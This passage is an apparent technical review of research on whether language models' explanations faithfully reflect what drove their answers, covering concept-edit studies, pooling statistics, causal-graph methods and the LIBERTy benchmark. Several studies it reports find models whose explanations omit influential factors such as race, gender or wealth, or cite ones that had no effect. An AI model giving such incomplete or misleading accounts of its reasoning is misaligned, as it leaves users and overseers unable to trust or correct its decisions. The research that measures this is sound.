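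KL is the sum of p′ · ln(p′/p) over the possible answers, where p and p′ are an answer's probabilities before and after the edit. In the nurse example, the effect of gender is 0.70 · ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42, and its citation rate is 0. The researchers measure the direct effect because they expect an explanation to name what influenced the answer directly.

The table shows the results for the question about two men at a bake sale, one rich and one with a low income.

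| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | Cited | GPT-4o: effect | Cited | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | | −0.34 | | 0.45 | |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answers, and never cited their wealth, which affected its answers most. GPT-3.5's explanations almost never mentioned wealth, but it scored 0.72 because they did cite the concept that most affected its answers.

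Claude's score means very little because all three of its effects round to 0.03, so the correlation depends on tiny differences between them. The correlation also doesn't reflect the overall size of the effects. On a question about which of two office workers is productive, GPT-4o scored 0.80 because its explanations always cited the workers' activities, even though no concept in the question had an effect above 0.03. The effects and citation rates are more informative than the score.

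### Why the estimates are noisy

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the investigator has to estimate the probability of each answer from a sample. With 50 answers, an estimated probability of 50 percent has a standard error of 7 percentage points. KL divergence is never negative, so this noise inflates small effects instead of cancelling out. For a question with three possible answers, the estimated divergence between two samples of 50 averages about 0.04 even if the edit changed nothing. If an answer appears only after the edit, the estimated effect is infinite, because that answer's estimated probability before the edit is zero.

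Larger samples would help, but 30 questions already required 14,900 answers from each model. Matton and colleagues instead use a Bayesian hierarchical model, which assumes that related concepts have effects of similar size and estimates them together. For each edit and each possible answer y, the model is

log [ P(y) / P(baseline answer) ] = α + β · I

where I is 0 for the original question and 1 for the edited one, so β measures how far the edit shifts the answer. The model treats the β values for all concepts in a category as draws from one bell curve with a mean of zero and a width σ, which it estimates from the whole dataset. The mean is zero because the same kind of concept may favour one candidate in one question and the other candidate in the next.

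If s is the standard error of a measured β, the pooled estimate is roughly

pooled β = measured β × σ² / (σ² + s²)

Suppose an edit appears to shift the log-odds by 1.0, with a standard error of 0.5. The pooled estimate is 0.80 in a category where effects are typically large (σ = 1), but 0.14 in one where they are typically small (σ = 0.2), because there the shift is probably noise.

The correlations are also noisy because a question may contain only three concepts. A second hierarchical model pulls each question's correlation towards the dataset average. This pooling changed the correlation for GPT-4o's rounded figures in the bake-sale table from −0.50 to −0.34.

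### When pooling misleads

The pooled estimates depend on how the concepts are grouped. GPT-4o sorted the concepts in the social-bias questions into 40 categories. Each category had too few concepts to share much information, so the researchers merged them by hand into identity, behaviour and context. Identity then included race, gender, wealth and disability. If a model responds strongly to wealth but not to race, the shared σ lies between the values that would suit each concept. The pooled estimate for wealth is then too small, and too much noise remains in the estimate for race.

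The model for the correlations also starts from the assumption that their average is near zero, which makes the faithfulness score too low when there are few questions. Matton and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis on smaller samples. The scores rose with the number of questions but changed by no more than 0.03 beyond 15 questions. Pooling can't remove errors that many edits share, such as the unrequested changes that double rewriting is meant to cancel.

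A cruder kind of pooling would compute a single correlation across the concepts from all questions. Suppose one question has concepts with effects of 0.1 and 0.2 and citation rates of 0.2 and 0.1, and another has effects of 0.8 and 0.9 and citation rates of 0.9 and 0.8. The explanations rank the concepts wrongly in both questions, but the correlation across all four concepts is 0.96. Matton and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating a correlation for each question and then an average across questions.

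### Social bias and medicine

The models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version), all now more than two years old. The 30 social-bias questions come from a dataset called BBQ and ask which of two people fits a description, usually without enough evidence to tell. The 30 medical questions come from licensing exams and describe a patient. The table gives the faithfulness scores with 90 percent intervals.

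| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.81 on the social-bias questions. Matton and colleagues note that the less capable models scored higher, but the intervals overlap too much to establish this. On five social-bias questions that did have a clear answer, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude each scored 0.95.

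Explanations often omitted the effect of safety training. In one question, a Black man fidgets with his pockets and a White woman asks about prices, and the model has to decide who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o usually declined to choose, and picked the person asking about prices only 8 percent of the time. With race and gender removed, it picked that person 95 percent of the time. Its explanations never mentioned race or gender. GPT-4o was also more than three times as likely to pick the person asking about prices when that person was a Black man, and its explanations left out this bias too.

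Claude showed the opposite mismatch on this question. About half of its explanations cited race and gender as a reason not to choose, but it declined just as often when the researchers removed race and gender from the question. The explanations could still be true, because a model with two sufficient reasons to decline would still decline if either one were removed.

The same problem affects the medical questions, where several symptoms often point to one diagnosis. One question describes a cheerleader who collapsed, is "noted to be anorexic", calls herself fat and refuses meals. All three models cited the eating disorder in every explanation, but removing it had an effect of at most 0.04, probably because the rest of the description still implied it. Matton and colleagues suggest that future work remove correlated concepts together.

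Other mismatches are harder to excuse. In its explanations for the same patient, Claude always cited her blood pressure and pulse, which had an effect of 0.07, but never mentioned that she was alert and oriented, which had an effect of 0.32. Removing that detail changed Claude's preferred answer from cognitive behavioural therapy to in-patient psychiatric treatment.

### Tests of newer models

Matton's group repeated the social-bias test on newer open models in September 2026 (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*). On 100 questions, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.78, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.73 and Gemma-4-12B scored 0.62. These scores are in the same range as the older ones, but the comparison is rough because the group changed the questions and the measure of effect.

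They also separate incomplete explanations, which omit an influential concept, from unsound ones, which cite a concept that had no influence. For Qwen3.5-27B, they counted 12 concepts with a much higher effect than citation rate, relative to the other concepts in the question, and 25 with a much higher citation rate than effect. To address incomplete explanations, they change the answer by having a second model delete every concept that the explanation didn't cite and then having the explained model answer the shortened question. In the nurse example, this would remove the applicants' genders.

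Deletion worked well on factual questions with an added misleading hint, such as a user's preference for one of the options. The correlation between effects and citation rates rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. On the social-bias questions, it rose only from 0.78 to 0.79 for Qwen3.5-9B, whose explanations cited different concepts from one run to the next. Luo and colleagues had enough answers to the hint questions to measure the effects directly, without a hierarchical model.

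*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model classified a case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted how it would classify a second case, such as a patient who differed from the first in one or two features. Reading the explanation eliminated 11 to 37 percent of the predictors' errors, but in 5 to 15 percent of cases, all five were wrong after reading it.

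One of these cases closely resembles the nurse example. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive straight into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it steered the car into the men.

Mayne and colleagues criticise Matton's method for changing one concept at a time, which misses interactions between concepts. They also report that it produced medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to breast-cancer records. Their own method avoids this inconsistency by pairing cases from real records. However, if the paired patients differ in both age and cholesterol, a changed answer doesn't show which one mattered.

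*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) measured average effects instead. It tested seven models on up to 2,500 applications per task and looked for concepts that changed decisions but rarely appeared in the models' stated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants with a minority religion, but religion appeared in its stated reasons in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision flipped. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women by about 3 to 5 percentage points, usually without gender appearing in their stated reasons.

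Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 medical exam questions and removed the concepts that each model cited, one at a time. The answer changed only 23.3 percent of the time. They conclude that most cited concepts did not drive the answer, but answers could also have stayed the same because medical descriptions are redundant. Even the changes may have little to do with the concepts, since paraphrasing the questions without removing anything changed the answers about 22 percent of the time, averaged over the six models.

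### A graph of the concepts a model perceives

All these studies examine concepts one at a time or in small groups. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, from June 2026, tries to describe a model's whole route to a decision:

text → concepts the model perceives → prediction

In this graph, the concepts come after the text, unlike in the earlier graphs, because they are what the model infers from the text. The graph may also contain arrows between concepts, such as one from fever to fatigue.

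The model being explained first labels a set of texts, and its labels replace the correct ones. It then proposes concepts that distinguish the classes and records which classes each concept supports in each text. In a task with the classes migraine, sinusitis and influenza, a headache might support migraine and sinusitis in one description and only migraine in another. Concepts that rarely help distinguish the classes are removed, leaving four or five per task.

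The original texts contain too few combinations of these values to infer a graph. The explained model therefore writes a chain of edits, starting from each text. Suppose a patient reports "a strong headache that gets worse in the light", and the model takes the sensitivity to light as evidence of migraine. The program may ask it to weaken that evidence, and the model might write that the headache has lasted since the morning. An edit becomes the next link in the chain if it passes two tests:

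- **Target:** the concept now supports the chosen class, or has stopped supporting it, as requested.
- **Side effects:** no more than one or two of the other concepts have changed, depending on the setting.

If an edit fails, the model receives an explanation of what went wrong and tries again, up to five times. After 11 rounds, a program infers the arrows from the statistical dependencies among the concepts and predictions in the accepted texts.

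The side-effects test is lenient because, with five concepts, a tolerance of two allows half of the other four to change. But a stricter test would discard more useful evidence. If fever affects how the model interprets three other concepts, a realistic edit to fever changes all three and fails even the current test, so the accepted texts may understate fever's influence.

### What the graphs predict

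The researchers built graphs for Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b on three tasks: diagnosing a disease from Toker and colleagues' artificial patient descriptions, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and choosing the better of two answers to a Reddit question. In the last task, each question has its own graph, because good answers about food and good answers about programming have little in common.

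Nobody knows the true graphs, so the researchers tested how well a concept's direct causes in the graph predict it. If the graph is right, those causes should predict the concept better than other sets of concepts do. For the final prediction, the table shows the accuracy achieved using its direct causes, followed by the average accuracy using sets that lacked at least one of them.

| Explained model | Disease | Film reviews | Better answer |
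|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.62 |

The graphs did better in all nine cases, by 2 to 8 percentage points. This comparison favors the graphs, because the average includes sets with very few concepts. Good predictors also need not be causes, as with the cardinal's red plumage. The test is nearly circular for film reviews, because the concepts include "enjoyment" and "overall quality", and each concept's recorded value is the class it supports according to the model.

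There is better evidence that the procedure settles on a stable result. As the chains grew, the graphs for Gemini and Qwen stopped changing, while those for gpt-oss-20b kept changing slightly. For the disease task, all three models proposed symptoms that Toker and colleagues had used to generate the descriptions. But the arrows differed between models, and no experiment tested whether they were right. The graphs also show which concepts matter, but not how large their effects are.

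### One model in every role

The explained model names the concepts, writes the edits and checks whether they pass. This makes sense because the graph is meant to show how that model interprets a text, and another model might count different things as sensitivity to light. But the researchers acknowledge that errors can carry over from one step to the next.

The main problem with having a model judge its own edits is that the check isn't independent. If a model fails to detect that its edit made a patient sound older, it will probably fail to detect this when judging the edit too. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag its own incoherent edits, but it rarely flagged any and was sometimes wrong when it did, so they didn't use its judgments. They then read 50 edits for each task themselves and found errors in 6 percent of the social-bias edits and 10 percent of the medical ones. In the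 question about buying drugs, GPT-4o had changed the people's genders when it was supposed to change only their race.

Concepts missing from a model's explanations may also be missing from such a graph. In a graph of GPT-3.5's choice of nurses, gender would drop out of the vocabulary if GPT-3.5's output indicated that gender supports neither applicant, as its explanations imply. The graph would then show a decision based on skills and age, repeating the misleading explanation. The swap exposed the effect of gender because it compared GPT-3.5's actual choices rather than its explanations of them.

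Arcuschin and colleagues divide the work more carefully. The model that proposes concepts is given only the applications, not the answers of the model being explained, and another model checks the edits for unintended changes. This check removed 42 percent of the proposed concepts. People also labelled 100 explanations to test the model that detects citations, and its labels matched theirs 84 percent of the time.

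Separate models can still miss the same things. The easiest safeguard for a team with only one model is to have people read a random sample of the edits and add concepts they suspect the model left out.

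## A benchmark built from known causal models

CEBaB evaluates explanation methods against edits by paid workers. In January 2026, Toker and colleagues released LIBERTy, a benchmark that takes its counterfactuals from causal models instead. They wrote the causal models and then had GPT-4o write texts from them, so they can produce a counterfactual by changing one concept and running the same process again.

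### One CV, written twice

In the causal model for CVs, gender, race and age have no causes. Equations determine the other concepts, for example:

education = 0.4 · (race + age + gender) + noise
work experience = 0.5 · age + 0.3 · education + noise
socioeconomic status = 0.45 · education + 0.25 · age + noise
quality = 0.3 · (education + volunteering + certificates + work experience) + noise

Every concept has a numerical code. Gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, race runs from 0 (Black) to 3 (Asian), and education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). The program rounds each result to the nearest permitted code. The explained models have to predict the quality label, which runs from "not recommended" to "recommended".

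One of the published CVs belongs to a 41-year-old Black woman in digital marketing, with a high-school education, nine years of experience and a low socioeconomic status. A CV like hers comes about as follows:

1. The program draws the noise, calculates the concept values and records both.
2. It picks one of 990 personas, each with a job, a reason for choosing it, a skill and a family anecdote. This woman once paused a family dinner to explain a new testing strategy.
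3. It picks one of 1,235 templates, which are outlines based on 342 real personal statements.
4. GPT-4o receives the concept values, the persona and the template, and writes the CV. It does not see the causal graph.

Without the personas and templates, GPT-4o's texts would be generic and repetitive.

To write the counterfactual CV, the program changes one concept, recalculates everything that depends on it with the same noise, and gives GPT-4o the new values with the same persona and template. Suppose the woman becomes a man. With some invented noise values, and with no volunteering or certificates in either case, the equations give:

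| Concept | Noise | As a woman | As a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.05 | 0.45, high school | 0.85, bachelor's degree |
| Work experience | 0.20 | 0.70, 6 to 10 years | 1.00, 6 to 10 years |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.10 | 0.35, low | 0.80, medium |
| Quality | 0.10 | 0.40, not recommended | 0.70, potential hire |

Gender does not appear in the equation for quality, so gender affects quality only through education. The recorded noise gives a single answer for her, whereas percentages alone would give a range.

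The published counterfactual for this CV changes her socioeconomic status from low to medium. In the graph, status affects only volunteering, which stays the same here. Both versions open with the same sentence and mention the family dinner, but the second also describes her leading teams and increasing client engagement. No equation in the causal model requires these additions, but LIBERTy counts them as an effect of status because GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the texts. A human editor told to change only the status would probably have left them out.

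### The limits of deterministic writing

Toker and colleagues call their reference effects exact because they set GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. The same instructions should always produce the same text. At higher temperatures, they explain, changing one concept often produces an entirely new story, and much of the difference between the two texts has nothing to do with the concept.

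A temperature of zero reduces the randomness but doesn't always remove it. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that ChatGPT could still write different code for the same task at this setting. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) attributes the remaining variation to hardware factors, such as graphics processors running many calculations at once. A LIBERTy counterfactual may therefore contain a few accidental changes in wording.

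Investigators could measure the noise in LIBERTy's reference effects by having GPT-4o write each original CV twice and comparing the classifier's scores for the two versions. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) used the same kind of repetition, with 20 identical runs of test questions.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* instead allows random wording but reuses the same randomness. A language model can choose a word by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If a program reuses those numbers after an intervention, the wording changes only where the intervention gives a different word the highest total. This requires access to the model's scores for all candidate words.

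### Three datasets, five models and eight methods

LIBERTy has three datasets, each with its own causal graph:

| | Workplace violence | Disease | CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Interview with a nurse | Patient's post in a medical forum | Personal statement |
| Label | No, verbal or physical violence | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Three levels of quality |
| Concepts | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Counterfactual pairs | 1,317 | 932 | 998 |
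| Average length in words | 351 | 311 | 313 |

The graph for workplace violence comes from a study of nurses in Minnesota. It includes arrows from gender and race to a nurse's department, so changing a nurse's gender can change the department too. In one published pair, a male psychiatric nurse becomes a female nurse in intensive care.

In the disease dataset, the disease label causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom doesn't change the disease but can still change a classifier's diagnosis. Of the seven symptoms, only sensitivity to light and nasal congestion affect another symptom, and both affect headache.

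Toker and colleagues trained three of the explained models (DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5) on texts from each dataset. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, received only instructions. GPT-4o classifies texts that it wrote.

They tested eight explanation methods:

- **Generated edits:** Gemini 1.5 Pro edits the text. Its prompt names the confounders it must keep and the mediators that may change.
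- **Matching by text:** three encoders search for similar texts with the new concept value. One is a general sentence encoder, one is an ordinary DeBERTa, and one is a DeBERTa trained to predict the label.
- **Matching by concepts:** one method looks for texts with the same predicted values for all other concepts, and another compares the predicted probabilities of those values.
- **LEACE:** this erases the linear trace of a concept from the model's representation.
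- **ConceptSHAP:** this divides the credit for predictions among concepts, using vectors from TCAV. Toker and colleagues used it only to rank concepts across a whole dataset.

All the matching methods average over three matches.

### What the scores mean

The error is the average of CEBaB's three distances. The second measure, order-faithfulness, compares two concept changes in the same text. For each class, it checks whether the method and the reference agree on which change raises the score more. The table shows both measures averaged over the datasets and models.

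| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with the label-trained encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with the sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with the ordinary encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated edits | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease dataset only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

A random ranking puts any two changes in the right order half the time, so it would score 0.50. The best method is about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Generated edits and LEACE appear to do no better than guessing.

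Llama accounts for part of this for generated edits. Their order-faithfulness for Llama's diagnoses was 0.10, far lower than guessing would give. Ties could explain such a low score, because a method that estimates exactly the same effect for two changes gets no credit if the true effects differ. Without Llama, generated edits average 0.54. They average about 0.67 for the three trained models on the violence dataset, so they are informative there.

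A method that always predicts no effect provides a baseline for the error. Its L2 distance and norm difference both equal the length of the true effect, and its cosine distance is undefined but can be set to 1. For DeBERTa on the disease dataset, the true effects have an average length of about 0.3, so the baseline error is about (1 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.53. Generated edits had an error of 0.63 and LEACE 0.62, so both were worse than predicting no effect. On the violence dataset, the baseline error for DeBERTa is about 0.63, and generated edits had a lower error of 0.39.

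Toker and colleagues tested LEACE only on the disease dataset and the three trained models, because it is unclear what a CV without any gender would be. In those three cases, LEACE had an average error of 0.65, compared with 0.59 for generated edits and 0.29 for the label-trained encoder. Symptoms can be absent, mild or strong, which allows six changes. Only two of these remove the symptom, and erasure is a poor substitute for the other four. There may also be a technical problem, because they describe calculating the erasure from the model's final layer but applying it at the embedding layer, where representations are different. If they did this, the result is weak evidence against LEACE itself.

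For global explanations, the methods ranked a dataset's concepts by average importance. The label-trained encoder put about 84 percent of concept pairs in the right order, generated edits 62 percent and ConceptSHAP 41 percent. Chance is again 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 16 points for a single random ranking of seven concepts. LEACE also scored 62 percent, but on only three rankings, and three random rankings would do at least as well about one time in ten.

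### Why generated edits won before and lost here

In Gat and colleagues' tests on CEBaB's restaurant reviews, ChatGPT's edits had an error of about 0.3 with one text, while every matching method had an error above 0.5. On LIBERTy, every matching method beat the generated edits on average. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reference texts. A language model can score well on CEBaB by editing texts as people do, but on LIBERTy it has to reproduce the consequences of the change in a causal model it has never seen. The matched texts come from that causal model, so they reflect its relationships.

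*CoBe*, a text-editing benchmark by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, similarly notes that editing a text to fit a hypothetical change requires understanding what causes what in the situation, whereas a language model can instead write whatever usually accompanies the new condition in its training data. If it gives a male applicant more experience because the two often occur together, the edit may look plausible but get the consequences of the change wrong.

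#### Human and machine-written references

It does not seem to matter whether people wrote the references. In their test on tweets, Gat and colleagues used references written by GPT-4, and ChatGPT's edits still beat matching. Those references were also edits of existing texts, so the result may depend on whether the references are made by editing a text or by writing it again from its causes.

CEBaB's graph has no arrows between concepts, so a correct counterfactual for food changes the food and leaves everything else alone. A language model that makes the same edit as a careful person has therefore produced a good counterfactual, and the charge that CEBaB rewards imitation is also too strong. The objection is stronger for CVs, where editing gender alone would miss its effect on education.

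#### Missed consequences

If generated edits failed because they missed consequences, they should do worst where changes have many consequences. The opposite happened:

| Dataset | Generated edits | Sentence encoder | Label-trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| CVs | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Disease | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

In the disease dataset, five of the seven symptoms affect no other symptom, so a small edit should be nearly ideal. But generated edits had their highest error on this dataset and their lowest on workplace violence, where changing gender, race or age can alter several other concepts. The sentence encoder's lead over generated edits comes almost entirely from the disease dataset.

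Something else must have gone wrong with the symptoms. One possibility is that LIBERTy removes a symptom by not mentioning it, whereas an editor may write that the patient has no fever. Another is that GPT-4o describes each symptom in stock phrases. Both versions of one published post mention a "minor instability, especially when moving quickly". A classifier trained on such posts may respond to these phrases and miss the same symptom in Gemini's wording. But stock phrases can't be the whole explanation, because the errors were even higher for Llama and GPT-4o, which had no such training. Reading a sample of Gemini's edits would be a good way to find out what went wrong.

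The prompt made little difference. Toker and colleagues tried four versions on the CVs with the three trained models, and the errors ranged from 0.54 to 0.59. They state that the best version named both the confounders and the mediators, and they used it everywhere else. In their results, however, its error was 0.57, and a version called "Fix All" had the lowest error. Despite its name, that prompt, as published, lists all the concepts and lets Gemini adjust those that depend on the changed one. The label-trained encoder's error here was 0.28, so choosing a different prompt would not have closed the gap.

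#### An encoder that resembles the classifier

The label-trained encoder is a DeBERTa trained for the same task as one of the explained models. This resemblance probably helps it:

| Explained model | Generated edits | Sentence encoder | Label-trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| T5 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
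| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The encoder's error is lowest for DeBERTa and highest for GPT-4o. If one DeBERTa model represents two texts as similar, another is likely to do the same, and the two models are likely to share any quirks in how they process the texts. For GPT-4o's judgments of CVs, the encoder's error was 0.50, about the same as always predicting no effect, while generated edits had a lower error of 0.43.

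The resemblance does not explain the whole reversal, because the sentence encoder has no special connection to any of the classifiers and still did slightly better than generated edits on average. On restaurant reviews, however, a similar encoder had nearly twice the error of ChatGPT's edits. Without the label-trained encoder, text matching would have only a small lead over generation.

It is also unclear why training on the label helps so much. Gat and colleagues found that an encoder trained to predict ratings did no better than choosing a review at random. Toker and colleagues suggest that their encoder learns which aspects of a text matter for the task, so it can ignore the persona and the template. One test would be to try several types of encoder with each classifier. If T5's errors were lowest with an encoder based on T5, the resemblance between encoder and classifier would be the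 main cause.

#### Averaging and style

Two smaller differences also favoured matching. One is that the matching methods averaged over three texts. On restaurant reviews, averaging over ten texts instead of one reduced their errors by 0.06 to 0.13. Averaging over three would probably reduce them less, but the sentence encoder's average lead over generated edits is only 0.06.

GPT-4o also wrote the originals, the references and the matches, while Gemini wrote the edits. If Gemini changes the style whenever it edits, the scores may shift for reasons unrelated to the concept. Reber and colleagues' double rewriting could reduce this error.

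### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

LIBERTy can also measure how strongly a model responds to each concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in all the class scores, so a model that moves all its probability from one class to another has a sensitivity of 2. For workplace violence and CVs, they compare this sensitivity with the concept's effect on the true label in the causal model.

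| Concept | True effect | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen-2.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: race | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Violence: gender | 1.27 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Violence: age | 1.15 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Violence: department | 1.23 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 1.20 |
| Violence: type of licence | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
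| CVs: race | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CVs: gender | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| CVs: age | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| CVs: education | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.14 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| CVs: certificates | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The models given only instructions usually responded less to race, gender and age than the trained models did. In the published abstract, Toker and colleagues report "markedly reduced sensitivity to demographic concepts" in proprietary models, though GPT-4o is the only one they tested. They suggest that the likely cause is developers' efforts to reduce bias after the initial training.

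Sensitivity is also reduced for non-demographic concepts. Llama's sensitivity in the violence dataset is between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, including the department, which has one of the largest true effects. GPT-4o's sensitivities to certificates and to a nurse's type of licence are also well below the true effects. Race in the violence dataset is an exception, since GPT-4o responded to it more than any of the trained models did and more than the true effect would justify.

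A simpler explanation for the low figures is that Llama and GPT-4o saw no examples from the causal model, so there is no reason to expect them to reproduce its invented coefficients. The trained models saw many examples and could learn how strongly each concept affects the label. In the CV dataset, gender affects quality only through education and its consequences. GPT-4o's sensitivity is about half the true effect for education and slightly more than half for gender. A model that gives less weight to degrees will also respond less to a change of gender that also changes the degree, even if nobody trained it to ignore gender.

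The instructions matter too, and neither the workplace violence prompt nor the CV prompt resembles an ordinary question about an applicant. The workplace violence prompt includes a statement that race, gender and age are known to be linked to the risk, which may explain GPT-4o's strong response to race. The CV prompt includes an instruction to use demographic information, but also a statement that all the candidates are already a good fit for the role.

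An investigator could test the suggested cause by comparing a model before and after the later stages of its training, which is possible for Llama because its developer publishes both versions. The comparison should hold the mediators fixed. If the later version responds less to gender but just as much to education, the training probably reduced its sensitivity to gender. The investigator should also measure how much the score changes when GPT-4o rewrites a text without changing any concept. Sensitivity adds up absolute changes, so accidental differences in wording can only increase it, and they may account for most of Llama's nearly constant 0.22.

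### Invented graphs and artificial text

Toker and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs simplify reality. In the equation for education, for example, race is a number from 0 to 3, and each step adds the same amount. They argue that the simplification does not matter, because an explanation only has to describe the classifier correctly, whether or not the classifier is right about the world.

This is a good defence of the references but not of the ranking of methods. The reference is a total effect, so it depends on the graph as well as the classifier. Both kinds of matching by concepts look for texts in which all the other concepts, including the mediators, are the same, so they estimate something closer to the direct effect. If gender affected education more strongly, the gap between direct and total effects would grow and these methods would probably look worse. Toker and colleagues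 designed the graphs so that investigators can also calculate direct effects, but tested the methods only on total effects.

Three is also a small number of graphs. In *CausalProfiler*, Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025) warn that benchmarks based on a handful of hand-made datasets lead to brittle conclusions, and propose generating many artificial causal models from stated assumptions. LIBERTy could be extended similarly by varying the coefficients and arrows, although GPT-4o would have to write new texts each time. The graphs inferred in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* could not replace the invented ones, because they don't supply known reference effects.

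Thirteen people recruited by Toker and colleagues rated the texts' coherence and fluency at about 4.8 out of 5. They could find or infer all the concept values in the disease posts and 98 percent of those in the interviews, but only 85 percent in the CVs. The CVs also had the least plausible counterfactuals, scoring 4.07, compared with about 4.6 for the other datasets. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive information. If it leaves out an applicant's race, changing the race may have no effect on the text, and every classifier will appear less sensitive to race.

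When the CVs do include this information, they state it more openly than most real CVs, which are more likely to hint at it through a name, a graduation year or a club. The applicant in digital marketing, for example, introduces herself as a "41-year-old Black/African American woman". A method that handles explicit statements may miss hints, and a classifier may react differently to the two. Toker and colleagues reply that language models write a growing share of real documents, which is a fair point about cover letters but a weaker one about old medical records.

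### From a good score to real documents

LIBERTy makes matching easier than it would be in practice. The noise terms are independent, and the dataset records every concept that affects both another concept and the text, so no hidden confounder can distort a match. The pool also comes from the same process as the texts to be explained. In a real collection of CVs, men and women with similar degrees may have attended different universities or applied in different years. If the classifier responds to such details and nobody has recorded them, matching will attribute their effect to gender.

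A low error on LIBERTy is therefore a reason to try a method on real documents, but it doesn't predict the error there. The label-trained encoder's error of 0.16 was measured on a classifier much like itself, using data with no hidden confounders. For a company that screens CVs with a large commercial model, the encoder's error of 0.50 on GPT-4o is more relevant, and it suggests looking for another method.

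The generated edits estimated total effects with high error, but an auditor looking for discrimination may want the direct effect, which LIBERTy's published scores do not cover.

An organisation with enough at stake could build a similar benchmark from its own documents. It would take templates from its real CVs, have a language model write the texts, and test the methods on its own classifier with several plausible causal graphs. If the same method did best with every graph, the choice of method would not depend on the causal links assumed in any one of them. A few hundred human edits of real CVs could provide a separate test for direct effects, though it would rely on the editors' judgment.

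## Models built so that concept effects can be read from inside

The methods described so far start with a finished classifier and estimate what it would predict for an input that does not exist. An alternative is to build a classifier that must base its predictions on named concepts. An investigator can then change a concept inside the model and calculate the exact effect on the prediction, without a counterfactual text or picture.

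### Concept bottlenecks

The standard design, which dates from 2020, is the concept bottleneck model. It has two parts:

concept scores = g(picture)
prediction = f(concept scores)

Training requires pictures with labels for every concept as well as for the class. Because f receives nothing but the scores, the effect of setting concept j to the value v is a subtraction:

f(scores with concept j set to v) − f(scores)

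Dominici, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. In one X-ray, the model finds a narrow joint space and bone spurs, and predicts grade 2. Setting the bone spurs to "absent" leaves the prediction at grade 2, so they have no effect on the predicted grade for this X-ray.

Their own model can also propose which concepts would have to differ for a grade of 1. In the example, the answer is a knee with bone spurs but without the narrow joint space. The model works as follows:

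1. An encoder turns the picture into a code z, from which the model predicts the concepts and then the class.
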